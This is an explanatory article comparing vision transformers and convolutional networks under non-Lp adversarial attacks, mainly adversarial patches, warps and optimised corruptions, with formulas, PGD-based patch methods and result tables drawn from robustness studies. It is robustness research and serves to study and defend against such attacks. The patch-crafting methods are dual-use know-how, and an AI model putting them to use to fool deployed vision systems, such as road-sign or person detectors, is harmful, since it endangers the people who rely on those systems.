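# Vision transformers versus convolutional networks under non-Lp adversarial attacks

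## What is being compared, and what is a non-Lp attack?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Most research on the subject uses ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Convolutional networks (CNNs) dominated the task from 2012, and vision transformers (ViTs) have competed with them since 2020. Someone who knows the inner workings of either kind of classifier can alter an image slightly, or alter one small part of it, so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still recognises the object. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They disagree about which design is harder to fool, and the answer may depend on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

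### One image through two networks

The usual input is a 224×224-pixel colour image, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The CNN in most comparisons is a ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its first layer slides 64 filters of 7×7 pixels over the image, two pixels at a time, which gives 64 maps of 112×112 numbers. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and shrinks the maps to 56×56. The blocks that follow use filters no larger than 3×3, and the maps shrink to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 while their number grows. Each block computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its input, y = F(x) + x, a shortcut that makes very deep networks easier to train. At the end, the network averages each map over its 49 positions, and a last layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores.

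Each number in the first set of maps depends only on a 7×7 region of pixels, called its receptive field. The receptive field is 11×11 after the pooling step and 19×19 after the next 3×3 filter. It grows faster as the maps shrink, and once the maps are 7×7, each further 3×3 filter adds 64 pixels to its width. Damage to one corner of the image therefore affects only one corner of the maps at first, and spreads only as the receptive fields widen.

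Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, did away with most of this machinery. Their ViT cuts the same image into a grid of 14×14 = 196 squares of 16×16 pixels. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and one learned matrix E turns them into a vector, the token. The model puts an extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the other 196 and adds a learned position vector to each of the 197:

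z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x₁₉₆E] + E_pos

Without the position vectors, the network would have no information about where each square came from. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in the base model. Each block has a self-attention layer, in which tokens exchange information, and a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to their input, as in a ResNet. The classifier uses only the class token from the last block.

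The self-attention formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed it for translation between languages. From every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. For a single token, the layer takes the inner product of its query with all 197 keys and divides by √d, which keeps the products from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the 197 results into positive weights that sum to one. The output for that token is the average of all 197 values under those weights. Several such operations, called heads, run side by side in each layer, and a further matrix combines their outputs.

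Vaswani and colleagues point out that one attention layer connects every position with every other, whereas convolutions with filters narrower than the input need a stack of layers to do so. A square at the top left of the photograph can thus affect one at the bottom right in the transformer's first block. The weight of that effect depends on the content of both squares, and an attacker can try to manipulate it.

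The designs also differ in what they need to learn. Every layer of a CNN has locality and translation equivariance built in, so neighbouring pixels are combined first and a pattern that moves across the image produces the same response in its new place. A ViT must learn nearly all spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on ImageNet without strong regularisation, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of ResNets of comparable size. With pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images, it outperformed them. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) then showed in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that a better training procedure could make up for the missing data. Their DeiT keeps the ViT architecture and trains on ImageNet alone. They present the small version, DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, as the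 counterpart of ResNet-50, the 50-layer ResNet.

### Designs in between

Several popular networks combine features of CNNs and transformers, so they do not fit neatly into either category. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that starts from tokens of 4×4 pixels and computes attention only inside windows of 7×7 tokens. The windows shift from one layer to the next, and neighbouring tokens merge between stages, so the grid shrinks from 56×56 to 7×7, as in a ResNet. *XCiT* (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that computes attention between feature channels instead of between tokens. Its tokens influence one another through shared statistics and, more directly, through 3×3 convolutions.

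MLP-Mixer has neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, mix information across tokens with a small network whose weights are the same for every image. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet step by step to make it more like Swin. They gave it 7×7 filters, fewer activation and normalisation layers, and a first layer that reads non-overlapping 4×4 squares. They added no attention, and ConvNeXt still overtook Swin on ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

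### An attack is a search in an allowed set

For an image x with the correct label y, a threat model fixes a set S(x) of images that the attacker may submit in its place. The attack looks for a member x′ of S(x) that the classifier gets wrong. In practice it looks for the member with the highest loss, the same measure of error that training tries to lower:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x)

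Everything that separates one kind of attack from another lies in S(x). Most research uses an Lp ball. The Lp norm of a change δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which for p = 2 is ordinary Euclidean length and in the limit p = ∞ is the largest single entry. The L∞ ball is then

S(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i }

With the common choice ε = 4/255, the attacker may raise or lower each of the 150,528 numbers by up to four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, a change that people can hardly see.

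A patch attack has a different set. The attacker picks a region R, may put any colours inside it, and must leave the rest alone:

S(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i outside R }

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a version of the patch attack in which an attacker prints a patch, places it in almost any scene and photographs the scene. Even a small patch can make the classifier predict the attacker's chosen class, and the same patch works on many images. Other attacks compute a new patch for each image, and some also optimise its position. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) contrasts Lp attacks, which aim to be imperceptible, with patch attacks, which are conspicuous and can change the pixels inside their region without limit.

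A 16×16 patch covers only 256 of an image's 50,176 pixels, about 0.5%, but it can be a large change under both the L∞ and L2 norms. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many pixels change. If the patch turns even one black pixel white, the change has the maximum possible size of 255/255, about 64 times the limit of 4/255. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, can also be larger for a patch. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value in the image by 4/255 gives a length of 6.1, while turning a 16×16 square from black to white gives 27.7. The L∞ ball also contains images with changes everywhere, which a patch cannot produce, so neither set of attacks contains the other. A classifier could therefore have perfect protection against one and none against the other.

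Warps give a third kind of set. A flow field V assigns a small displacement to every position, and the new image takes its colour at (i, j) from the old image at (i, j) + V(i, j), with interpolation between pixels. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) penalises uneven displacement instead of placing an Lp limit on pixel changes. A warped image can look unchanged and still lie far outside any small L∞ ball around the original, because shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the values along it by the full range.

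Snow, fog and compression damage need one more idea. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, write the altered image as x′ = A(x, δ), where A is a differentiable effect and δ its hidden settings. In their snow attack, δ holds the intensities of individual snowflakes. In the JPEG attack it is a change to the compressed code of the image, which the attack then converts back into pixels. The allowed set is

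S(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε }

The formula again contains an Lp norm, but this norm limits the snowflakes. The pixels under a bright flake may change by far more than ε. "Non-Lp" therefore means that the set of allowed *images* is not an Lp ball around the original.

### How the attacker searches, and how training can respond

Some sets of image changes are small enough to test every one. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) tested all 2,511 combinations of nine horizontal shifts, nine vertical shifts and 31 rotations on each image, and counted the attack as a success if any combination made the model misclassify the image.

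Most sets are far too large for that. A white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, uses the gradient instead, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one step:

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y)) )

Each step of projected gradient descent moves every pixel value by α in the direction that increases the loss, then clips any value outside the allowed set back to its border. For a patch, it changes only the pixels in R. For snow, it backpropagates the gradient through A to the snowflakes and clips δ.

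If PGD finds no adversarial example in forty steps, a better search may still find one, so a model's accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on its true robustness. APGD sets its step sizes automatically. AutoAttack needs no manual tuning and combines two versions of APGD with two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients.

The main defence builds the attack into training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states the aim as a game between two optimisers, in which the model's weights θ should minimise the worst loss that the attacker can reach:

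minimise over θ the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images using the model's current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked versions. This lowers accuracy on clean images. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, a standardly trained ResNet-50 labelled 76.1% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under an L∞ attack at 4/255. After adversarial training at 8/255, the figures were 54.5% and 38.9%. The trainer also has to choose the set S(x) in advance, and the protection may not extend to a set not used in training.

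### Counting the damage

Studies report two main measures. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly under attack. Fooling rate is the share of images the model originally labeled correctly that it mislabels under attack. These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A labels 80% of clean images correctly and 40% under attack, while model B labels 70% and 38.5% correctly. A has the higher robust accuracy, but its fooling rate is 50%, compared with 45% for B, so B is more robust by that measure. Since ViTs and CNNs often differ in clean accuracy, a comparison should state which measure it uses.

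ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), measures robustness to random distortion rather than to attack. It applies noise, blur, weather and digital damage chosen without reference to the model, and its summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. An attack using the same kind of snow searches for the snowfall that does the most harm. A classifier that withstands 99 of 100 possible snowfalls on every image would score 99% on a random draw and zero against an attacker who finds the hundredth. Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, where their effects did moderate damage with random settings and caused large drops in accuracy after optimisation. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, averages a model's accuracy over eight optimised attacks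 (JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor) into a score called UA2.

### Where the question came from

The claim that transformers are harder to fool dates from 2021 and rests mostly on Lp attacks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked models with standard training on 1,000 ImageNet images. With PGD at ε = 0.001, a small ViT kept 55.4% robust accuracy and a ResNet-50 variant kept 28.2%. AutoAttack lowered these figures to 48.1% and 13.2%. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. At ε = 0.01, roughly two and a half grey levels, every model's robust accuracy was close to zero.

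Bhojanapalli and colleagues reached a more guarded conclusion after comparing ViTs and ResNets pretrained on the same three datasets. They found the ViTs at least as robust on a broad range of tests when the pretraining set was large enough. When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the ViTs did worse than ResNets on random corruptions but better against PGD perturbations of one grey level.

Neither study could show how much of this came from attention. Shao and colleagues deliberately used public models that different teams had tuned separately, because a common recipe might have favored some designs. Their small ViT had 49 million parameters and was pretrained on 14 million images, while the ResNet-50 variant had 25 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet. Extra data is probably not the whole explanation, because two CNNs with even larger pretraining sets kept only 23.0% and 24.7%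 under the same PGD attack. The split between CNNs and transformers is also less clear in the paper's 2022 revision, where ConvNeXt-S, a pure CNN, kept 15.9% under AutoAttack and the attention-based Swin-S kept 7.9%, both far below the plain ViTs.

The remaining difference between the models is their training recipe, which can considerably affect even ordinary accuracy. Before changing any layers to develop ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%.

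## Which is easier to fool with an adversarial patch?

Three teams compared DeiT with ResNet under patch attacks in 2021 and 2022 and reached different conclusions. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, found the two designs about equal once the ResNet was trained with the transformer's data augmentation. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, used a different attack, which fooled the transformer twice as often as the ResNet. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, found that either design could be more robust, depending on how many pixels inside the patch the attacker may alter and by how much. All three teams used ImageNet and paired models of roughly similar size, so their results probably differ because of the attacks and the training recipes. In June 2025, *Attacking Attention of Foundation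 Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* still described the literature on transformers and CNNs as conflicting.

### Textures from a dictionary

Bai and colleagues tried to remove the differences in size and training that had confounded earlier comparisons. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, reaching 76.8% and 76.9% clean accuracy respectively. The training recipes still differed. ResNet-50 used momentum SGD, with weight decay as its only regularisation. DeiT-S used AdamW and three augmentations: RandAug, which applies random distortions to an image; MixUp, which blends two whole images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels.

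For the patches they used the Texture Patch Attack from *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), which is designed for an attacker who can see a model's output scores but not its weights. Optimising a patch pixel by pixel without gradients would take a great many queries, so Yang and colleagues prepared textures in advance. They took training images of each ImageNet class, masked out the regions that mattered little to the decision of VGG19, an older CNN, and passed the rest through that network. For each image they recorded how strongly each pair of feature maps responded together, which captures texture but not position. They grouped these records into 30 clusters per class and, starting from random noise, generated one texture image to match each cluster. This gave them a dictionary of 30,000 textures across the 1,000 classes.

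For each photograph, a small network learns through reinforcement learning where to place a patch, which texture to use, and which part of the texture to cut out as the patch. Its reward increases as the attacked model's score for the correct class falls. If the model still classifies the photograph correctly, another such network adds another patch, up to a fixed limit.

Bai and colleagues limited the attack to four patches and 10% of the image, and counted any wrong label as a successful attack. Robust accuracy was 19.7% for ResNet-50 and 47.7% for the transformer, DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues suspected that the three augmentations explained the gap, so they retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of them.

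| Network | Augmentations | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug, MixUp | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug, CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp, CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
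| DeiT-S | all three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

Training with CutMix alone raises ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 29.4 points, more than the 28-point gap to DeiT-S. The remaining difference depends on which ResNet is the fair match for DeiT-S. The ResNet trained with the same three augmentations keeps 48.6% accuracy, 0.9 points more than DeiT-S. The best ResNet in the table, trained with RandAug and CutMix, leads by 4.7 points. That lead somewhat overstates the ResNet's advantage, because it is the best of eight training recipes and DeiT-S had only one. When Bai and colleagues raised the limit to ten patches, the best ResNet kept 34.5% accuracy, 5.6 points more than DeiT-S.

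The effect of one augmentation depends on which others are used. MixUp adds 11.8 points to the plain ResNet but takes 9.3 points away from a ResNet that already has CutMix. Testing only the ResNet with both, which scores 39.8%, would still have shown the transformer eight points ahead.

CutMix probably helps as much as it does because it resembles the Texture Patch Attack. CutMix training pastes a rectangle from one photograph, such as a car, over another, such as a dog, and the network learns that the picture is still mostly dog. The attack pastes squares of another class's texture over the dog. Bai and colleagues suggest that the occlusion and mixing in CutMix are the likely reason for the gain. Their experiment does not test whether the same training helps against a patch of optimised noise, which doesn't look like any class.

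Bai and colleagues added CutMix to the ResNet but report no patch attack on a DeiT-S trained without it. Such a network would overfit and lose ordinary accuracy, so that comparison would have had its own problems. Still, CutMix may account for as much of the transformer's 47.7% as of the ResNet's 48.6%.

### Free pixels in a single square

Gu and colleagues matched the training recipes more strictly. They trained ResNet-50 with exactly the settings of DeiT-S, and ResNet-18 with exactly those of DeiT-Ti, the 5-million-parameter version. DeiT's recipe includes CutMix, so both networks in each pair were trained with it. Clean accuracy was 79.85% for DeiT-S and 78.79% for ResNet-50, and 72.18% for DeiT-Ti and 69.39% for ResNet-18.

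They took this care because changing only the normalisation had a large effect in a side experiment, which attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A patch fooled the network on 51.3% of images with weight standardisation alone and on 71.1% with group normalisation as well, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. This twenty-point difference is as large as many of the differences that other work attributes to attention.

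Their main attack is white-box and follows LaVAN. The attacker picks a 16×16 square that coincides with one of DeiT's tokens, fills it with random noise, and runs projected gradient descent on it for up to 10,000 steps of 2/255, with no limit on the final colours. Gu and colleagues averaged their results across 19,600 images that both networks in the pair had classified correctly before the attack.

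They also ran a control without an attacker, applying 15 kinds of random corruption at the highest severity to randomly chosen squares in 10,000 images. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

| Squares altered, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 3, adversarial | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 99.9 |
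| 4, adversarial | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |
| 32, random corruption | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96, random corruption | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160, random corruption | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196, random corruption | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |

A single optimised square covering 0.5% of the image fools DeiT-S twice as often as ResNet-50. Four squares fool DeiT-S every time and ResNet-50 in 87.2% of cases. Random damage reverses the ranking. With 160 of the 196 squares corrupted, ResNet-50 fails on 43.4% of the images and DeiT-S on 22.1%. Gu and colleagues trace both differences to the transformer's self-attention.

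The transformers remained easier to fool under several variations of the attack. When the attacker had to produce a specific wrong label, the fooling rate was 24.9% for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, which makes the patch hard to see, the rates for a 16×16 square fell to 4.1% for DeiT-S and 2.9% for ResNet-50. With a 32×32 square under the same limit, they were 38.7% and 20.9%. Successful attacks also needed fewer steps on the transformers. They took an average of 294 steps on DeiT-S and 455 on ResNet-50, and 65 on DeiT-Ti and 342 on ResNet-18.

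Not all vision transformers share this weakness. Gu and colleagues trained several other networks in the same setting and found that Swin, which computes attention inside small windows, was as robust as the CNNs. LeViT, a hybrid of convolution layers and attention blocks, fell between the CNNs and the ViTs. One patch fooled MLP-Mixer, which works on tokens but has no attention, on 31.36% of images, almost the same rate as ResNet-50. On this evidence, a single patch most easily fools networks with attention over the whole image.

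### Where the ranking flips

Fu and colleagues designed Patch-Fool specifically for transformers. It raises the classification loss, as LaVAN does, and also increases other tokens' attention to the attacked token. In a ViT, it attacks the token that receives the most attention in the fifth layer. A ResNet has no attention to measure, so Patch-Fool instead attacks the square where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. Fu and colleagues ran the search for 250 steps and tested the attack on 2,500 ImageNet images.

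They used the official pretrained models instead of training their own. Their DeiT-S has 79.53% clean accuracy and their ResNet-50 has 76.15%, the level ResNet-50 reached before modern training recipes. DeiT-S kept 6.25% robust accuracy with one attacked square and 0.20% with two, while ResNet-50 kept 24.00% and 6.65%. The smaller models showed a similar gap with one square, where DeiT-Ti kept 4.01% and ResNet-18 kept 12.66%. Among the largest models, the gap nearly vanished with one square, where DeiT-B kept 22.12% and ResNet-152 kept 22.64%, but it was wider with two, at 1.32% and 7.41%.

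Fu and colleagues obtained these figures using only the classification loss for both designs, without the attack's attention term. When they also chose patch positions at random, so that attention played no part in the attack, DeiT-S still kept only 7.41% accuracy, against 31.57% for ResNet-50. Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B from 22.12% to 18.95%. Most of the damage therefore comes not from targeting attention but from an ordinary gradient search over a full square of pixels, which Gu and colleagues also used.

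Sparse Patch-Fool, a variant of the attack, limits the number of pixels that the attacker may change, and DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50 only when that limit was low. With 0.05% of the image's pixels changed, about 25, all inside one 256-pixel square, DeiT-S kept 68.99% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 57.01%. With 0.30% changed, about 150 pixels in the square, DeiT-S fell to 26.84% and ResNet-50 to 30.69%. ResNet-50 stayed ahead as the attacker changed more of the square.

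Spreading the changes out has the opposite effect. Fu and colleagues let the attacker change 0.5% of the pixels, about 250, and increased the number of squares those pixels could be spread across. With one square, accuracy under attack was 7.89% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. With sixteen squares, the two were almost level, at 1.44% and 1.24%. When the attacker could use the whole image, accuracy was 3.57% for DeiT-S and only 0.16% for ResNet-50.

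Those last figures for DeiT-S also show a fault in the search. Measured robust accuracy rose from 1.44% to 3.57% when the attacker could change pixels anywhere instead of only inside sixteen squares. True robust accuracy cannot rise when this limit is relaxed, because the attacker can still choose to stay inside the squares. The search must therefore have missed attacks that exist, so differences of two or three points in these tests are not very reliable.

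Mild Patch-Fool lets the attacker change every pixel in the patch but limits the size of each change. With a limit of 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.83% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.16%. DeiT-S still led at 32/255, by 45.83% to 35.18%, but fell behind at 128/255, with 14.50% against 24.64%. Fu and colleagues conclude that the density and strength of the changes inside a patch determine which design is more robust. A few faint or scattered changes resemble an Lp attack, against which DeiT did better in their tests, but a dense, strong patch reverses that advantage.

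The training recipe may account for part of that pattern. Gu and colleagues applied the same 8/255 limit to one square and found DeiT-S slightly more vulnerable than ResNet-50, with fooling rates of 4.1% and 2.9%. Fu and colleagues' results convert to fooling rates of roughly 16% for DeiT-S and 33% for ResNet-50. Their attack was more damaging to both networks, perhaps because it picked its target square, but the rate was about four times as high for DeiT-S and about eleven times as high for ResNet-50. The main difference between the two ResNets is that only Gu and colleagues' was trained with DeiT's recipe. If that explains ResNet-50's larger increase, the transformer's advantage under weak patches comes partly from its training, and a well-trained ResNet might be harder to fool at every patch strength. This remains a guess because nobody has run Mild Patch-Fool on the recipe-matched pairs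 in these studies.

For strong patches, the same mismatch strengthens Fu and colleagues' conclusion. Despite its older training recipe, their ResNet withstood the attack better than DeiT-S did when the attacker could change every pixel in a square without limit.

They also attacked two networks after adversarial training against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. With one square, DeiT-Ti kept 22.48% accuracy and ResNet-18 kept 23.48%, compared with 4.01% and 12.66% before that training. The one-point gap is 25 of 2,500 images and could be chance. The gap with two squares, 6.25% against 11.58%, was too large to be chance, and with four squares the networks kept 0.72% and 2.69%. Training against Lp attacks therefore helped both designs and helped the transformer more at one square, but didn't put it ahead. Under an ordinary PGD attack at 2/255, the same DeiT-Ti led the same ResNet-18 by 41.83% to 37.18%,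 so choosing between them on Lp robustness alone would favor the one that is weaker against patches.

### Why the answers differ

Two of the teams report robust accuracy and one reports fooling rates. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy puts the results on roughly the same scale.

| Attack and training | ResNet-50 fooled | DeiT-S fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Textures on up to 10% of the image, each network with its own augmentations | 74% | 38% |
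| Textures on up to 10% of the image, same augmentations | 36% | 38% |
| Free pixels in one square, same recipe | 31% | 62% |
| Free pixels in one selected square, official models | 68% | 92% |

The recipe explains the first disagreement, between a large transformer lead and a tie. It cannot explain why a tie under textures turns into a 31-point deficit under free pixels, because the ResNet had DeiT's augmentations in both cases. That change comes almost entirely from the transformer, whose fooling rate rises from 38% to 62% while the ResNet's falls slightly. (The networks are not identical, since Gu and colleagues followed DeiT's full recipe and Bai and colleagues a shortened one.)

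Patch area does not explain the difference, since the larger patches fooled DeiT-S on fewer images. Those patches covered ten per cent of a 224×224 image, which is about 5,000 pixels or nearly twenty tokens, while the free-pixel attack covered only one token's worth. What the attacker may put in the patch evidently matters more than the patch's size.

A white-box attacker can set each of the 768 colour values in a 16×16 patch separately, using the model's gradient at every step, and can produce patterns that occur in no photograph. The texture attacker must choose among 30,000 images that imitate the surfaces of real objects, and can learn only from the model's scores. Gu and colleagues rejected black-box attacks for their own study as too weak, because they rarely fool a model when the patch covers half a per cent of the image.

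Bai and colleagues' attack may not have reached full strength, even for a texture attack. Yang and colleagues reported success on more than 99% of images for a range of CNNs while covering about 3% of the picture. In Bai and colleagues' test, a plain ResNet-50 still correctly classified about a quarter of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, with up to 10% of the picture covered. The accuracies from that test are therefore best read as upper bounds, and a longer search could reveal a difference between two networks that now appear equally robust.

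The texture dictionary comes from the features of VGG19, and Yang and colleagues tested it on ResNet, DenseNet, ResNeXt and MobileNetV2, all of them CNNs. Textures drawn from a CNN's features may well mislead other CNNs more than they mislead a transformer. If so, the test was easier for DeiT-S than for the ResNet with CutMix, which still matched it. Correcting for this would move the texture result towards the one that Gu and colleagues found.

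A patch fools the transformer more often when it lines up with the token grid. When Gu and colleagues placed the 16×16 patch at random, so that it usually covered parts of several tokens, the fooling rate for DeiT-S dropped from 61.5% to 47.9%, though they report that it was still more vulnerable than ResNet. A ResNet has no token grid, so if its rate stays near 30.6%, alignment accounts for about 14 of the 31 points between the two networks. A patch made for one token of DeiT-S still fooled the network in about 8% of cases after being moved exactly 16 pixels, onto the neighbouring token, but in fewer than 0.3% after being moved one pixel.

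An attacker who can edit the image file can easily align the patch with the grid. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a road sign can't control where the grid falls, so the unaligned figure of 47.9% is more relevant for physical attacks, though it still assumes a patch computed for one particular image.

### Newer networks

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are old models. Later work tests stronger ones, but mostly in papers about defences, which report undefended accuracy as a baseline and do not match the models' training recipes.

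*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the Patch-Fool team) tested patch attacks on pretrained ConvNeXt and Swin-V2 classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Clean accuracy was 83.9% for ConvNeXt and 83.4% for Swin-V2. The original Adversarial Patch method, with 500 steps and a random position, reduced these to 4.7% and 0.5%, and LaVAN reduced them to 3.9% and 0%. GDPA, which uses a second neural network to design and place the patch, barely worked, leaving 77.1% and 75.7%. The team concludes that ConvNeXt is the more robust of the two. This ranking agrees with the free-pixel results on older models, but under the two stronger attacks the gap is only about 40 images in 1,000, and both networks misclassified more than 95% of the images. The ranking also seems at odds with Gu and colleagues' earlier finding that Swin's windows make it as robust as a CNN, though that finding was for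 patches the size of one token.

Large-scale pretraining has not removed ViTs' vulnerability to patches. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, a ViT that learns its features from images without labels. A 40×40 patch, covering 3.2% of the image, reduced accuracy to 3.6% for ViT-B/16 and 7.2% for DINOv2 under the Adversarial Patch method, 7.4% and 13.0% under LaVAN, and 31.9% and 37.6% under GDPA. DINOv2 did slightly better under all three attacks, partly because its clean accuracy was higher (83.8% against 80.5%). These figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports one accuracy of 100.3%, and most of its results for an attack with several patches are identical to those for GDPA with one. The paper also describes ViTs as particularly susceptible compared with CNNs, but its experiments include no CNN.

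Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (*Vision Transformers*, 2025) fine-tuned four versions of ViT-B/16, each pretrained differently, to decide whether a picture shows a person. They then optimised patches with simulated creases, as if printed on clothing. The patches made the classifiers miss the person in 99.97% of cases for DINO, 66.40% for a ViT with supervised pretraining, 65.17% for DINOv3, and 40.04% for a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset. This 60-point range within one architecture is about twice the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 in the matched free-pixel test.

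It is uncertain how much of that range comes from pretraining. The patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, enough to hide a good part of a person. The number of optimisation steps also differed between models, from 3,024 for the most resistant one to 5,328 for DINOv3. The paper gives DINOv3's clean accuracy as 81.00% in one place and 94.20% in another. Even so, a difference between one pretrained transformer and one pretrained CNN could easily come from their pretraining rather than their architecture.

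### Patches made for someone else's network

An attacker without access to the model may reuse a patch made for another one, and transformers seem to resist such patches very well. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applies patches optimised on three CNNs (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) to other networks. The patches succeeded on only 0.71% of images for ViT-B/16 and 0.67% for Swin-Tiny, compared with 58.00% for SqueezeNet. ResNet-50 kept 60.85% accuracy. Adding random impulse noise to the patched images cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 12.49%, but raised the success rate on ViT-B/16 only to 5.70%.

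However, the patches were all made on CNNs, and SqueezeNet was one of them. Patches seldom work well on models other than the one they were built for. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, no 16×16 patch made on one of their four networks fooled another on more than 2.2% of images. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the same for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A patch trained on one model was of practical use only against that model, and patches transferred poorly between CNNs and transformers. A transformer's resistance to patches made on CNNs protects it from an attacker who has only those patches, but it doesn't imply resistance to an attacker who has the transformer's weights or trains patches on another transformer.

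## How does a patch mislead each kind of network?

The usual explanation for the transformer's weakness against free-pixel patches is attention capture, in which the attacked token draws so much attention from the other tokens that its content outweighs theirs. Gu and colleagues gave this explanation in 2021, as did Chattopadhyay and colleagues in 2026. CNNs have no attention weights, so explanations for them concern how far a patch's influence can spread through stacks of small filters. Experiments partly support both explanations, but most of those on attention capture show only that it can happen. Far fewer show that ordinary patches work that way.

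### How one token can take most of the attention

Gu and colleagues write the update of token i as a weighted sum over all tokens:

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(Zᵢₘ)

The logit Zᵢⱼ is the inner product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by √d. If all 197 tokens have logit 0, each receives 1/197 of the attention, or about 0.5%. If a patch raises one token's logit to 8, the exponential of that logit becomes e⁸ ≈ 2,981 while the others stay at 1. That token's share of the attention is 2,981 / (2,981 + 196), or about 94%, and the 196 tokens that still show the dog divide the remaining 6%.

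This formula simplifies a real transformer block by omitting the shortcut and the value matrix. The shortcut adds each token's old content back to the attention output, so a token whose attention goes entirely to the patch still keeps some of its own content. With the value matrix included, the attacked token k contributes αᵢₖvₖ, its weight times its value, so a large weight does harm only if the value is harmful too.

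### What the attention and gradient maps show

For both designs, Gu and colleagues computed the gradient at each pixel of an attacked image, which measures how strongly that pixel affects the score of the wrong class the network predicts. In DeiT-S, a 16×16 patch accounted for 2.21% of the total gradient and contained the largest single value in 9.63% of cases. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.55% and 0.25%. The patch covers 0.51% of the image, so its share of the gradient was close to its share of the area in ResNet-50 and about four times that in DeiT-S.

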